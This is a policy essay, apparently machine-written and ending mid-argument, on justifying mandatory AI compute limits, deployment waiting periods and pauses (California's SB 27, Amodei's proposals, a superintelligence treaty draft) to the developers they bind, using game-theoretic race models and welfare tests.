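# Justifying Mandatory AI Compute Limits and Pauses to the Developers They Bind

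## What the rules would require, whom they would bind, and what justification means

Mandatory limits on AI development are laws that would restrict how much computing power a company may use for advanced AI research, make it wait before putting a new model to certain uses, or stop some kinds of development. Supporters want to slow the development of the most capable systems until the methods for testing and controlling them catch up. The laws would mostly bind frontier developers, the handful of companies that train AI models at or near the current highest level of capability. They would also affect nearly everyone else, because they would delay products and might prevent accidents.

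The rules would usually limit compute, the processing power a developer uses to train, test or run AI. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step, and the largest training runs take more than 10^25 of them. The rules would usually target recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build the next ones faster. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote at the end of November 2026 that models cannot yet do this without people but could become "capable of it in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

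California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating frontier AI developers. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, treats the three laws as a de facto national standard. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its requirements include disclosure, whistleblower protection and, from 2028, outside audits. Unlike these requirements, the proposals of late 2026 would oblige developers to slow down.

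### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026 State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The legislature has not yet taken it up; its session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027 (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the bill's terms in *Analyzing SB 27*. They write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They advised one of the bill's co-sponsors and want the bill to pass.

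The main duties fall on a "very large frontier developer", defined as a company that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and has spent more than $1 billion in the past twelve months on frontier AI research and development (R&D), counting both compute and staff pay. From 1 April 2027, such a company would face two restrictions.

One is a compute cap, under which the company could put no more than a set percentage of its compute into frontier R&D, which covers training, experiments and running AI agents. The amount of research allowed would therefore depend on how much compute the company uses for everything else. If the legislature set the cap at 40 per cent, a developer with 100 units of compute that now uses 60 for research would have to move 20 of them to customers or safety work, or buy chips until its total reached 150. A rival with few customers would find the same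 cap much more burdensome, because it has no profitable use for the surplus.

The other is a deployment lag, a form of waiting period. It runs from the last change to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour. Until it ends, the developer may train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security. It may not use the model to automate frontier R&D, or use its output to improve frontier architectures or training methods. The public could therefore be using a new model before the developer's own researchers could use it for this work.

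The draft leaves both the percentage and the length of the lag blank, so it is unknown how strict these rules would be. From July 2027, the California Office of Emergency Services could also limit the rate of AI progress in other ways, or set a minimum share of compute for safety. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute among risk mitigation, research and customers. By Lifland and colleagues' reading, independent checks on those reports would not begin until October 2028.

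The bill's boundaries affect both its fairness and its effectiveness. Neither restriction applies to models below 10^25 FLOP, and the $1 billion test counts only spending on models above that line, so a company might arrange its research to stay exempt. Startups could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without any lag. Each developer also chooses how to measure its own operations, which Lifland and colleagues consider unfair because a company with a wide mix of chips has more room to pick a method that favors it.

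Other bills are harsher or milder than SB 27. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes SB 11, introduced the same day, as an outright moratorium, and KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) mentions a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, relies on state-assigned evaluators and on emergency orders that could suspend a model's training, use or release. A federal law could override much of this state legislation. Newsweek reports that a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress would displace state rules on AI model development for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it.

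### What the developers themselves propose

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) names five elements for a law on frontier AI: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. In *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, Parekh (2026) sets out what each would require of companies at or near the frontier. Companies would have to assess risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclose serious incidents. Government testers or licensed third parties could block both releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories with the same access as an employee, much as bank supervisors do in banks.

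The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help to improve the next one. Amodei calls it "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). The limit has the same basic design as SB 27's deployment lag. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, and The Straits Times takes the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of investor pressure on laboratories.

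Pacing, the last element, would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of any model whose safety and security had not kept up with its capabilities. Amodei also writes that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. The two positions are consistent only if "pausing" means halting the whole field. For a developer whose training run the regulator blocks, the threshold is a pause, because the law requires the developer to stop until it meets a condition.

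*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal law to mainly set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he argues that compliance with an AI statute should not protect a company from claims by people it injures through lack of reasonable care.

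Capability thresholds need a way to measure capability. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and Amodei's essay credits the company for it, according to Parekh. If a model assigns probabilities p₁, …, p_N to the N words of a passage, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A lower score means better prediction, and a model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten scores 10.

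Unlike a compute cap, a limit stated in perplexity would restrict what AI can do, and a developer could use any amount of compute as long as its model stayed within the limit. Perplexity is a doubtful measure for this purpose, because the score depends on which text the testers choose, and skill at predicting text is not the same as the ability to do harm. It would become part of a coercive rule only if a government set a limit in terms of perplexity and penalized developers who broke it.

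### The treaty draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely, which they expect could take decades. A bill that US lawmakers unveiled in September 2026 would ban superintelligence permanently, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence' as tech CEOs urge U.N*.

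Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The 10^24 limit is a tenth of the SB 27 threshold. Two models that anyone can download, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), exceed it. Better algorithms could make a limit on training size ineffective, so the coalition would also restrict research that advances toward superintelligence or would undermine inspection. To check compliance, it would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

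This would therefore bind a different group from SB 27, including university departments with modest clusters and scientists who work on training algorithms with no commercial interest. Scher and colleagues argue that the rules need this breadth because a partial halt would let development continue elsewhere. They estimate that if only America paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They concede that the agreement would forgo benefits from AI, end the American lead, and hurt industry and financial markets, and that inspections could leak sensitive information. They also accept that it would create some risks of authoritarian control, though they think the present course carries more.

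### Who stands to gain or lose

The leading laboratories lose time and freedom of action. A waiting period stops them from using their best model in their own research, and rivals can see from public reports how they divide their compute. In return they get some assurance that those rivals are under the same restraint. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the companies that the California bills would put at a disadvantage, although critics often describe safety rules as a favour to incumbents.

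The effect on laboratories that are catching up depends on how much they spend. SB 27 does not cover a laboratory that spends less than $1 billion a year, so it gains ground while the leaders wait. One just above that threshold bears the full burden without the leaders' customer revenue, and a ceiling on capability would end its chance of overtaking them. Developers that publish their models' weights have a further difficulty, because no one can make every user wait once the weights are public. The treaty would stop these developers from training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP.

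The treaty would hurt chipmakers badly, because it tracks their products and removes the demand for ever larger training runs. SB 27 might do them little harm, because a developer can raise its research allowance by buying more chips and using them to serve more customers.

Investors risk slower growth, and staff risk losing the value of their shares and, in some cases, their line of work. The evidence so far is limited, and not all of it suggests that they will lose out. Anthropic's stock was up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced its delays, although one morning's price is weak evidence. Staff may also be reassigned rather than dismissed. According to Parekh, the company has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, with over 100 more to follow.

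Under all of the main proposals, users would keep today's models but wait longer for better ones. The wait could be far more serious for patients if AI would otherwise have produced a treatment in time for them. People at risk from a catastrophe stand to gain safety, and most of them have no share in the profits from the AI development that endangers them. Future generations have the longest-lasting stake, because they would inherit the benefits of a successful technology or the consequences of a disaster. Some of them might never exist, and none can take part in the decision.

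One person may hold several of these roles. A nurse in Ohio may use a chatbot at work, own Anthropic shares through a pension fund, have a father with Parkinson's disease, and face the same risk of catastrophe as everyone else. Anyone justifying the rules to that nurse has to weigh all of those interests together.

### Coercion, and justification to each

Nobody owes Anthropic a justification when it chooses to wait 14 days, but a developer is owed one when a statute coerces it. The state coerces a developer when it threatens a penalty to make the developer give up a course of action, whatever the developer thinks of that action's merits. Under SB 27, the threat is an injunction and fines for each violation and each day of up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. The bill also leaves that percentage blank. Only the attorney general could enforce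 the law, and it carries no criminal penalties. Under the treaty, states that refuse to comply could face measures including sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, the disruption of their AI projects.

A company has no life or feelings of its own, so the burden of coercing a developer falls on people: its owners, its employees, and those who planned around its freedom to operate. These people are owed reasons for the coercion, just as anyone else would be.

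The most common defence of a coercive law is that it does more good than harm overall. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that this reasoning ignores the distinction between persons. Someone who endures a painful operation to be healthier later gets the benefit themselves, but when a law delays a cure and lowers the risk of a disaster, a patient who dies waiting does not get the safety that other people enjoy. A justification to each person therefore has to give that patient a sufficient reason to accept the rule, and the fact that others gained more may not be sufficient. The patient does not have to actually agree, because people can refuse good reasons out of stubbornness or to get a better deal.

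Economists use two standard tests to draw this distinction. A Pareto improvement, named after Vilfredo Pareto, makes at least one person better off and no one worse off. Hardly anyone has grounds to complain about such a change, but few laws achieve it. A Kaldor-Hicks improvement, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who both published on it in 1939, requires only that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do.

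Defenders of the weaker test reply that losses even out over many laws, so that nearly everyone comes out ahead in the long run. This is plausible for road schemes and tariffs, but much less so for a loss that ends a life or a company, since the loser is no longer there to gain from later laws. Analysts also usually measure gains and losses by what people would pay, which gives more weight to those with more money.

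### The choice of baseline

The result of each test depends on what the rule is compared with. The table applies both tests to an imaginary rule that slows every laboratory. The numbers are invented, in a common unit of value, and are based on the assumption that the leader does better under shared restraint than in a race.

| Party | Compared with today's race | Compared with a world without the technology | Compared with the leader going on while others stop |
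|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | +10 | +50 | −30 |
| Laboratory catching up | −10 | +10 | +10 |
| Patient awaiting a cure | −20 | +10 | −15 |
| Person at risk, with no other stake | +50 | −10 | +30 |
| Total | +30 | +60 | −5 |
| Pareto improvement? | No | No | No |
| Kaldor-Hicks improvement? | Yes | Yes | No |

Each column compares the same rule with a different baseline. Compared with the race, the rule leaves the patient and the laboratory catching up worse off. Compared with a world without the technology, both gain, and only the person at risk loses, because they still face some danger that AI created. Compared with the leader going on alone, the rule fails even the Kaldor-Hicks test, which requires only that the winners gain enough to be able to compensate the losers.

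Today's race is the natural baseline for predicting a rule's effects, since it is what would happen without the rule, but using it still requires a forecast. If Anthropic would have kept its 14-day wait anyway, a 60-day law delays each of its models by 46 extra days. If it would have dropped the wait, which it describes as an experiment, the law delays each model by the full 60. The race baseline is also morally biased because it treats a developer's present ability to put others at risk as something the developer owns, so that taking it away counts as a loss on a par with the patient's.

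Using a world without AI as the baseline removes that bias but introduces others. Developers cannot complain of lost profits, because all of those profits come from AI. However, any use of AI that adds even a slight risk to a bystander counts as unjustified, and a treatment that a laboratory could have ready next year counts as a pure windfall to the patient.

The freedom to proceed while others stop is the weakest of the three as a common standard, because each developer may want it but they cannot all have it. Some developers would have it, however, such as a company just below SB 27's spending line or a laboratory in a country outside a treaty, and extending the rule to them would take it away.

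The baseline even affects what counts as coercion. In "Coercion" (1969), Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by asking whether a proposal makes someone worse off than in the normal or expected course of events, and then noted that the expected course can differ from the morally required one. A fine for training a dangerous model makes a developer worse off than it expected to be, but if the developer had no right to impose the danger, the fine leaves it no worse off than it was entitled to be. Calculating gains and losses cannot settle whether it had that right.

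## When a binding rule serves the developers' own interests

A coercive rule is easiest to justify to a developer that is better off under it. Supporters of compute caps and waiting periods can argue that each frontier developer would rather go slowly if its rivals had to go slowly too. None of them can trust the others to hold back, so a law that binds them all provides an assurance they cannot give each other. This argument compares the law with today's race, so it doesn't depend on whether the developers had a right to race. However, it has to hold for each developer separately.

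### Herdsmen and hockey players

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, worth nearly +1 to him, but bears only a fraction of the −1 in harm from the extra grazing because the whole group shares it. Every herdsman reasons the same way and adds animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought that appeals to conscience would not help, and noted that voluntary taxes "would favor the conscienceless". His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", and he gave taxes and parking fines as everyday examples.

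A majority vote is not enough to justify a rule to each person, since a majority can vote for a rule that ruins the rest. Hardin accepted that some would do badly, writing that "injustice is preferable to total ruin". His herdsmen are so alike that a rule that saves the pasture probably serves all of them. The same may not be true of developers, who differ greatly in size and in their chances of winning.

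*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) starts from a Newsweek report on a brain injury to Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. Players went without helmets out of vanity, fear of ridicule, and a belief that helmets would put them at a disadvantage. After seeing Green, Don Awrey said he would start wearing one whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that television viewers in Boston knew he did not. Another player said that if the league required helmets, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind".

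A 2005 Taipei Times column about Schelling adds that players almost always favored a helmet rule when they voted in secret. A secret vote is better evidence of what players want than their conduct on the ice, where a player may go without a helmet only because the others do. A player who votes for the rule knows that helmets are a good idea and wants to be sure that wearing one will not make him lose games.

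### Carlsmith's race

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, describes two countries racing to build superintelligence. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if your side builds it first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. The same numbers can apply to two companies.

To work out what each developer would choose, suppose it values its own success at 1, its rival's success at v (from 0 to 1), and extinction at 0. Suppose it also values restraint at the average of 1 and v if humanity survives. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

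| What happens | Expected value to the developer | If v = 0 | If v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.9 × (1 + v)/2 = 0.45(1 + v) | 0.45 | 0.675 |
| Both rush | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4v = 0.25 + 0.2v | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| It rushes alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Its rival rushes alone | 0.4v | 0 | 0.2 |

Each developer's payoff is 0.2 + 0.25v higher when both show restraint than when both race, so both gain from a rule that effectively restrains them. If one developer expects the other to race, it does better by racing too, because racing yields 0.25 + 0.2v, which is greater than the 0.4v from restraint for every v up to 1.

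If the rival holds back, a developer's best choice depends on v. Rushing alone is worth 0.5, so the developer will also hold back without enforcement only if 0.45(1 + v) > 0.5, or v > 1/9. Above that value the game is a stag hunt, in which each developer does best to hold back as long as it expects the other to do so. Below it the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by rushing whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint to joint rushing.

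A value of 1/9 is low. A developer with v = 0 considers a rival's safe success no better than everyone dying, and hardly any employee would agree. A company run purely for its shareholders might come close to that view, because its shares would be worthless after either a rival's total victory or human extinction. Whether a binding rule serves the developer's interests therefore depends partly on whose interests those are taken to be.

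Two other assumptions in the example are somewhat doubtful. If both developers use these numbers, each thinks it is the safer builder, and at most one can be right. The example also assumes that people use the extra time well enough to cut the risk to 10 per cent. If restraint cut the risk only to 40 per cent, joint restraint would be worth 0.3(1 + v), which is still better than the race, but it would last without enforcement only if v exceeded 2/3.

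### What enforcement has to add

In a stag hunt, a developer mostly needs to know what its rivals are doing. Inspectors and public reports on compute might be enough, since a developer that can see the others holding back has no reason to rush.

That knowledge does not help in a prisoner's dilemma, so the law has to penalize rushing. When v is 0, a developer gains 0.05 by rushing alone, so the expected penalty must exceed 5% of what outright success is worth to it. If success is worth $1 trillion, the expected penalty must exceed $50 billion, and if regulators catch only half of all violations, the fine must exceed $100 billion. Nobody can yet say whether SB 27's fines would be large enough, because the draft leaves their percentage of revenue blank. A fine due after the race must be larger still, because half the time nobody would be left to pay it. An injunction that stops a training run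 before it finishes is more useful, because it removes the gain from rushing.

*The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper by Ali Dasdan (2026), gives two general conditions for a race that nobody wants, with computer-checked proofs. The first is that every player does better by racing, whatever the others do. Universal racing is then the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which nobody gains by changing course alone. The second is that every player prefers universal restraint to universal racing, so the equilibrium leaves everyone worse off. Both conditions hold in Carlsmith's example when v is below 1/9.

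If the players are identical, both conditions must hold for racing to be the only equilibrium and bad for everyone. Unequal players can end up in the same race even when one of them would hold back if the other did. In Dasdan's example, both players get 3 if they both hold back and 1 if they both race, and a player who holds back alone gets 0. The first player would get only 2 by racing alone, so it prefers joint restraint, but the second would get 4. The second player does better by racing whatever the first does, so the first has to race too, and both get 1. A law that restrained the second player would raise both payoffs from 1 to 3, so even a developer that would hold back if others did has a reason to want the law to bind everyone.

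The threat of losing future cooperation can sometimes replace a penalty. Suppose developers agree to hold back until they detect a breach, and then to race forever. Dasdan shows that the agreement holds only if G/L ≤ ψδ/(1 − δ) for each developer, where G is what it gains by cheating once, L is what it loses in each later period when cooperation ends, ψ is the chance of detection, and δ is the weight it gives to the next period relative to the present one. With v at 0, G is 0.05 and L is 0.2 on Carlsmith's numbers, so δ must be at least 0.2 if detection is certain and at least 0.71 if the chance of detection is one in ten.

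This reasoning applies better to a waiting period than to a final race to superintelligence. Companies train new models repeatedly, so rivals can respond to a breach of one waiting period by ignoring the next, but they can't respond to a breach that wins the race outright or kills everyone. Dasdan also points out that nobody has measured δ or ψ for AI development.

The developers already describe their position in these terms. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies petitioned in the summer of 2026 for an international way to slow AI development, saying that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he thinks pacing is "in everyone's interest".

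Anthropic once promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that approach in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives "a collective action problem" as the reason: if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company now separates what it will do regardless of what others do from what it will do only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, it also says it expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier do so "in a verifiable manner".

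A company in a stag hunt would say this, but so would a company in a prisoner's dilemma that hoped to make its rivals relax. The statements are good evidence that developers see a gain in joint restraint, but weaker evidence that they would comply without penalties, because nobody has yet offered them a verified slowdown to join.

If developers signed a contract to pause instead of asking for a statute, they might violate competition law, which is generally hostile to rivals who agree to produce less. Lawfare asks whether laboratories may lawfully make such an agreement. The contract would also not bind any developer that declined to sign it.

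### More danger can mean less need for enforcement

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) compares several simple games. In an arms race, a player gives up one unit to build, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten, so each player should build regardless of what the other does. In what Grace calls a suicide race, any building destroys everything, so nobody has a reason to build.

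Her third game falls between these two, with a 50 per cent chance that building ends in disaster. A player who builds alone expects −1, compared with 0 if neither builds, so neither player wants to build first. But if the other player builds, building gives −6 and holding back gives −10. With these payoffs, building is the better choice when the risk of disaster is below 45 per cent if the other player holds back, and below 90 per cent if the other player builds. Grace made up the payoffs to show that the best choice depends on the numbers, so these percentages are only illustrations.

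A developer that is almost certain of disaster therefore doesn't need a law to restrain it for its own sake. Enforcement benefits developers most when the risk is high enough that they all prefer joint restraint, but low enough that each is still tempted to rush.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed model with the same pattern. Two states each choose whether to race or to pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C. W is the winner's advantage, so a W of 1 means that the winner takes everything. A state that pauses while its rival races is less likely to win, especially when the technology is predictable.

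Let P be a state's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, s the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85 here), and σ the uncertainty about the technology. Let B = (1 − s)/σ, which measures the advantage of racing against a state that pauses. A state will pause in response to a pause if

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

It will pause even against a racing rival if

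C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

For two evenly matched states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each does what it expects the other to do, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of trust. Above 8.9, both pause. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that is less sure how the race will turn out has less to gain by racing.

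These thresholds show when a moratorium would last without enforcement. A binding moratorium only has to leave both states better off than if both raced, and in this model it always does. When both pause, each has the same chance of winning as when both race, and the 15 per cent risk disappears, so both gain whenever C is 0 or higher. That result depends heavily on how the model treats a pause, which takes no time, delays no benefits, and removes all of the danger. The model also has only two players, who choose once.

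Roussel and colleagues argue that governments now see losing control of AI as worse than they used to. They cite open letters, new safety institutes and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 per cent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity. This evidence shows growing alarm, but not how any government weighs catastrophe against victory, which is what C measures. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the public call for a ban on superintelligence.

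### The developer that expects to win

In Carlsmith's example as worked out above, both developers have an even chance of winning. With v at 0, a developer that is 95 per cent sure of winning expects 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 from the race and 0.45 from the rule, so the rule makes it slightly worse off. Assurance about its rivals is of little use to it, because it already expects to beat them. Unless someone pays it the difference, the rule is not in its interests.

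On Carlsmith's numbers, few developers could make this complaint. A developer that places no value on a rival's safe success (v = 0) prefers the race only if its estimated chance of winning is above 90 per cent. That threshold rises with v and reaches 100 per cent at v = 1/9, so a developer that values a rival's safe success at more than a ninth of its own gains from the rule, however far ahead it is. More developers could make the complaint if the delay reduced risk by less. If the risk under restraint were 40 per cent instead of 10, a developer with v = 0 would prefer the race once its chance of winning passed 60 per cent.

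The leader's loss also depends on assuming that restraint is worth the average of the two victories, which removes its lead. If the rule left it a 53 per cent chance of the outcome it wants, instead of 50, it would expect 0.9 × 0.53 = 0.477 and gain slightly from the rule. If it kept its 95 per cent chance, it would expect 0.855.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, where a joint pause leaves the odds of winning unchanged, the state that is behind is the one reluctant to pause. Suppose the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both states make the same choice, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. The leader will then pause at any value of C if its rival does. The state that is behind will match the leader's pause only if C is at least 3.6, because sprinting while the leader is paused is its best chance of overtaking.

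Whether the leader or the follower has the stronger complaint therefore depends on how the rule treats an existing lead. An equal waiting period for everyone would roughly preserve the laboratories' order. The treaty draft would cap every developer's training runs at 10^24 FLOP, which would remove much of the leader's advantage. SB 27's spending threshold would let smaller laboratories narrow the gap.

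Dasdan recognises that a likely winner may prefer the race, but gives three reasons to doubt it. An AI that escapes control would harm the winner as much as anyone else. No developer can be sure in advance that it will win. Leads may also be short, because rivals can copy or rediscover the winner's work. Dasdan cites the reasoning models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025 as an example.

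Carlsmith's numbers already include the danger to the winner, and the developer that puts its chance of winning at 95 per cent still prefers the race. The other two reasons are stronger here. The developer may be wrong about its chance, and if the true figure is below 90 per cent, it gains from the rule. If its lead would be short, winning the race is worth less than it thinks, and a fall of just over 5 per cent in that value would make the rule the better choice.

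Dasdan's critical caveat is that the argument works only if catastrophe is likely and severe enough to outweigh even a winner's gains, and only if developers take that danger into account when they decide. The paper does not estimate the probabilities. A developer that thinks the danger is small will not see the rule as in its interests, and that disagreement needs separate treatment.

### Rivals that the rule does not reach

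A law in California or Washington does not bind developers in other countries. If it holds one developer back while a foreign rival rushes, the bound developer in Carlsmith's example expects 0.4v, compared with 0.25 + 0.2v in an open race. It is worse off by between 0.05 and 0.25, depending on v, because the law restrains it without any assurance that its rival will hold back too.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, made this objection to a ban on superintelligence in 2025, arguing that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted by Roussel and colleagues). It noted that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, had just announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Carlsmith favors restraint but thinks many AI safety advocates have been too slow to admit that it could help authoritarian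 states gain lasting dominance.

Schelling's paper helps show how widely a rule must apply. He defines k as the smallest number of people who can restrain themselves and be better off than if nobody did, even if everyone else free-rides. Whether a group gains can depend mainly on how many people join it or on how many stay out. Whalers who want a lighthouse need only enough members to share the cost, but a few whalers who respect a quota gain nothing if enough others hunt without limit.

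AI safety research is like the lighthouse, because a handful of companies could pay for it and everyone could use the results. Slowing the AI race is more like the whaling quota. But Schelling assumed identical players, and an AI laboratory three years behind is much less of a threat than one three months behind.

A rule with partial coverage can still serve the developers it binds if outsiders are unlikely to overtake them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among one another's closest rivals, and a domestic rule assures each of them that the other two are bound as well. Suppose v is 0, and let q be the chance that a foreign laboratory uses the delay to build first. A bound developer expects 0.45(1 − q) under the rule and 0.25 from a race it has an even chance of winning. It does better under the rule as long as q is below 4/9, or about 44 per cent.

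The size of q depends mainly on how long the rule delays developers at home and how far behind the foreign laboratories are. Scher and colleagues put the catch-up time at around six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggests that China hopes to keep the gap to one or two years. Carlsmith uses an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a laboratory with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause might slow this progress by reducing research overall, or AI-assisted research might speed it up.

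Short delays look much safer than long ones for the developer they bind. Gould and Bostock forecast that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 126 days. That is about two-thirds of a six-month lead, but about a sixth of a two-year lead. A pause of several years would use up either lead.

Supporters of domestic rules reply that slowing American laboratories also slows the laboratories that copy them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill, and worse algorithms and models to steal. Distilling a model means training another one on its outputs, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. Astral Codex Ten adds that without smuggled chips and stolen American advances, the gap between American and Chinese laboratories might be four or five years.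 Anthropic also treats copying as important, and wants policymakers to disrupt distillation of American models and tighten controls on chips.

The reply is strongest against laboratories that depend heavily on copying, because a copier can catch up with the leader but cannot pass it by copying alone. But Chinese laboratories also do original work. Brookings describes how limited access to advanced chips has pushed them toward better algorithms and more efficient engineering. An American slowdown would not stop that work, and it would let them close more of the gap through their own research.

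The effect on copying also depends on the form of the rule. Lifland and colleagues propose several options. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving models, which companies could meet by putting all of their compute into serving customers. That would leave copiers with nothing new to copy. Another option would let a company use a model for AI research only after a delay, perhaps nine months from the end of training. A rule like that, or SB 27's deployment lag, would still delay the next American model, but a foreign laboratory could distill the latest one as soon as it went on sale and use the result in its research months before the company that built the model could use it in its own.

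Wider coverage would answer the objection more fully, but it is harder to arrange. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's safety evidence without passing its secrets to competitors, and courts can enforce the regulator's decision. Carlsmith doubts that two rival powers could find an inspector both would trust with their most sensitive methods. The research institute IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China on AI to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance.

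A legislature that does not want to wait for a treaty could begin with a short waiting period at home and lengthen it only when foreign rivals accept similar limits and inspection. Developers would then bear the heavier burden only when their foreign rivals did too. Anthropic's policy already makes some of its own commitments depend on its competitors in this way.

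## When developers and the public disagree about the risk

Whether a rule serves a developer's interests depends on how dangerous the race is, and people's estimates of that danger differ by a factor of ten or more. The same rule can leave a developer better off under one set of estimates and worse off under another.

Suppose a developer has an 80 per cent chance of winning the race and values a rival's safe success 0.3 times as much as its own. As in Carlsmith's race, restraint is worth the average of the two victories if humanity survives. Here that average is 0.65.

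| Estimates | Extinction risk if it wins | If its rival wins | Under restraint | Value of racing | Value of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 50% | 60% | 10% | 0.424 | 0.585 |
| Sceptical | 5% | 10% | 2% | 0.814 | 0.637 |

The developer gains from the rule under the alarmed estimates, but loses under the sceptical ones. With the alarmed estimates, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.424 and the rule is worth 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585. If the three risks rise together from the sceptical estimates to the alarmed ones, the developer starts to gain from the rule once the risk from its own victory passes about 29 per cent.

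Economists usually judge whether people are better off by what they prefer. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) explain in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* why this standard is less convincing when people are uncertain. If Alice swaps her banana for Bob's apple because she prefers apples, nobody can tell her she is mistaken. But if Ann and Bill bet on the price of oil because she thinks the chance of a high price is two-thirds and he thinks it is one-third, they can't both be right.

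A developer's preference for racing depends on both its tastes, such as valuing a rival's success at 0.3, and its beliefs, such as putting the risk at 5 per cent. Even by the sceptical estimates, racing carries a 6 per cent risk of extinction, compared with 2 per cent under restraint. A developer that held those estimates but didn't mind who won would prefer the rule, valuing it at 0.98 and the race at 0.94. The sceptical developer's objection therefore comes partly from its wish to win.

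### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Suppose two laboratories are competing for a prize worth 100, and each thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning. Each expects 80 from racing, while restraint would be worth 60 to each. Both prefer to race, so by the ordinary Pareto test, a law imposing restraint would make both worse off.

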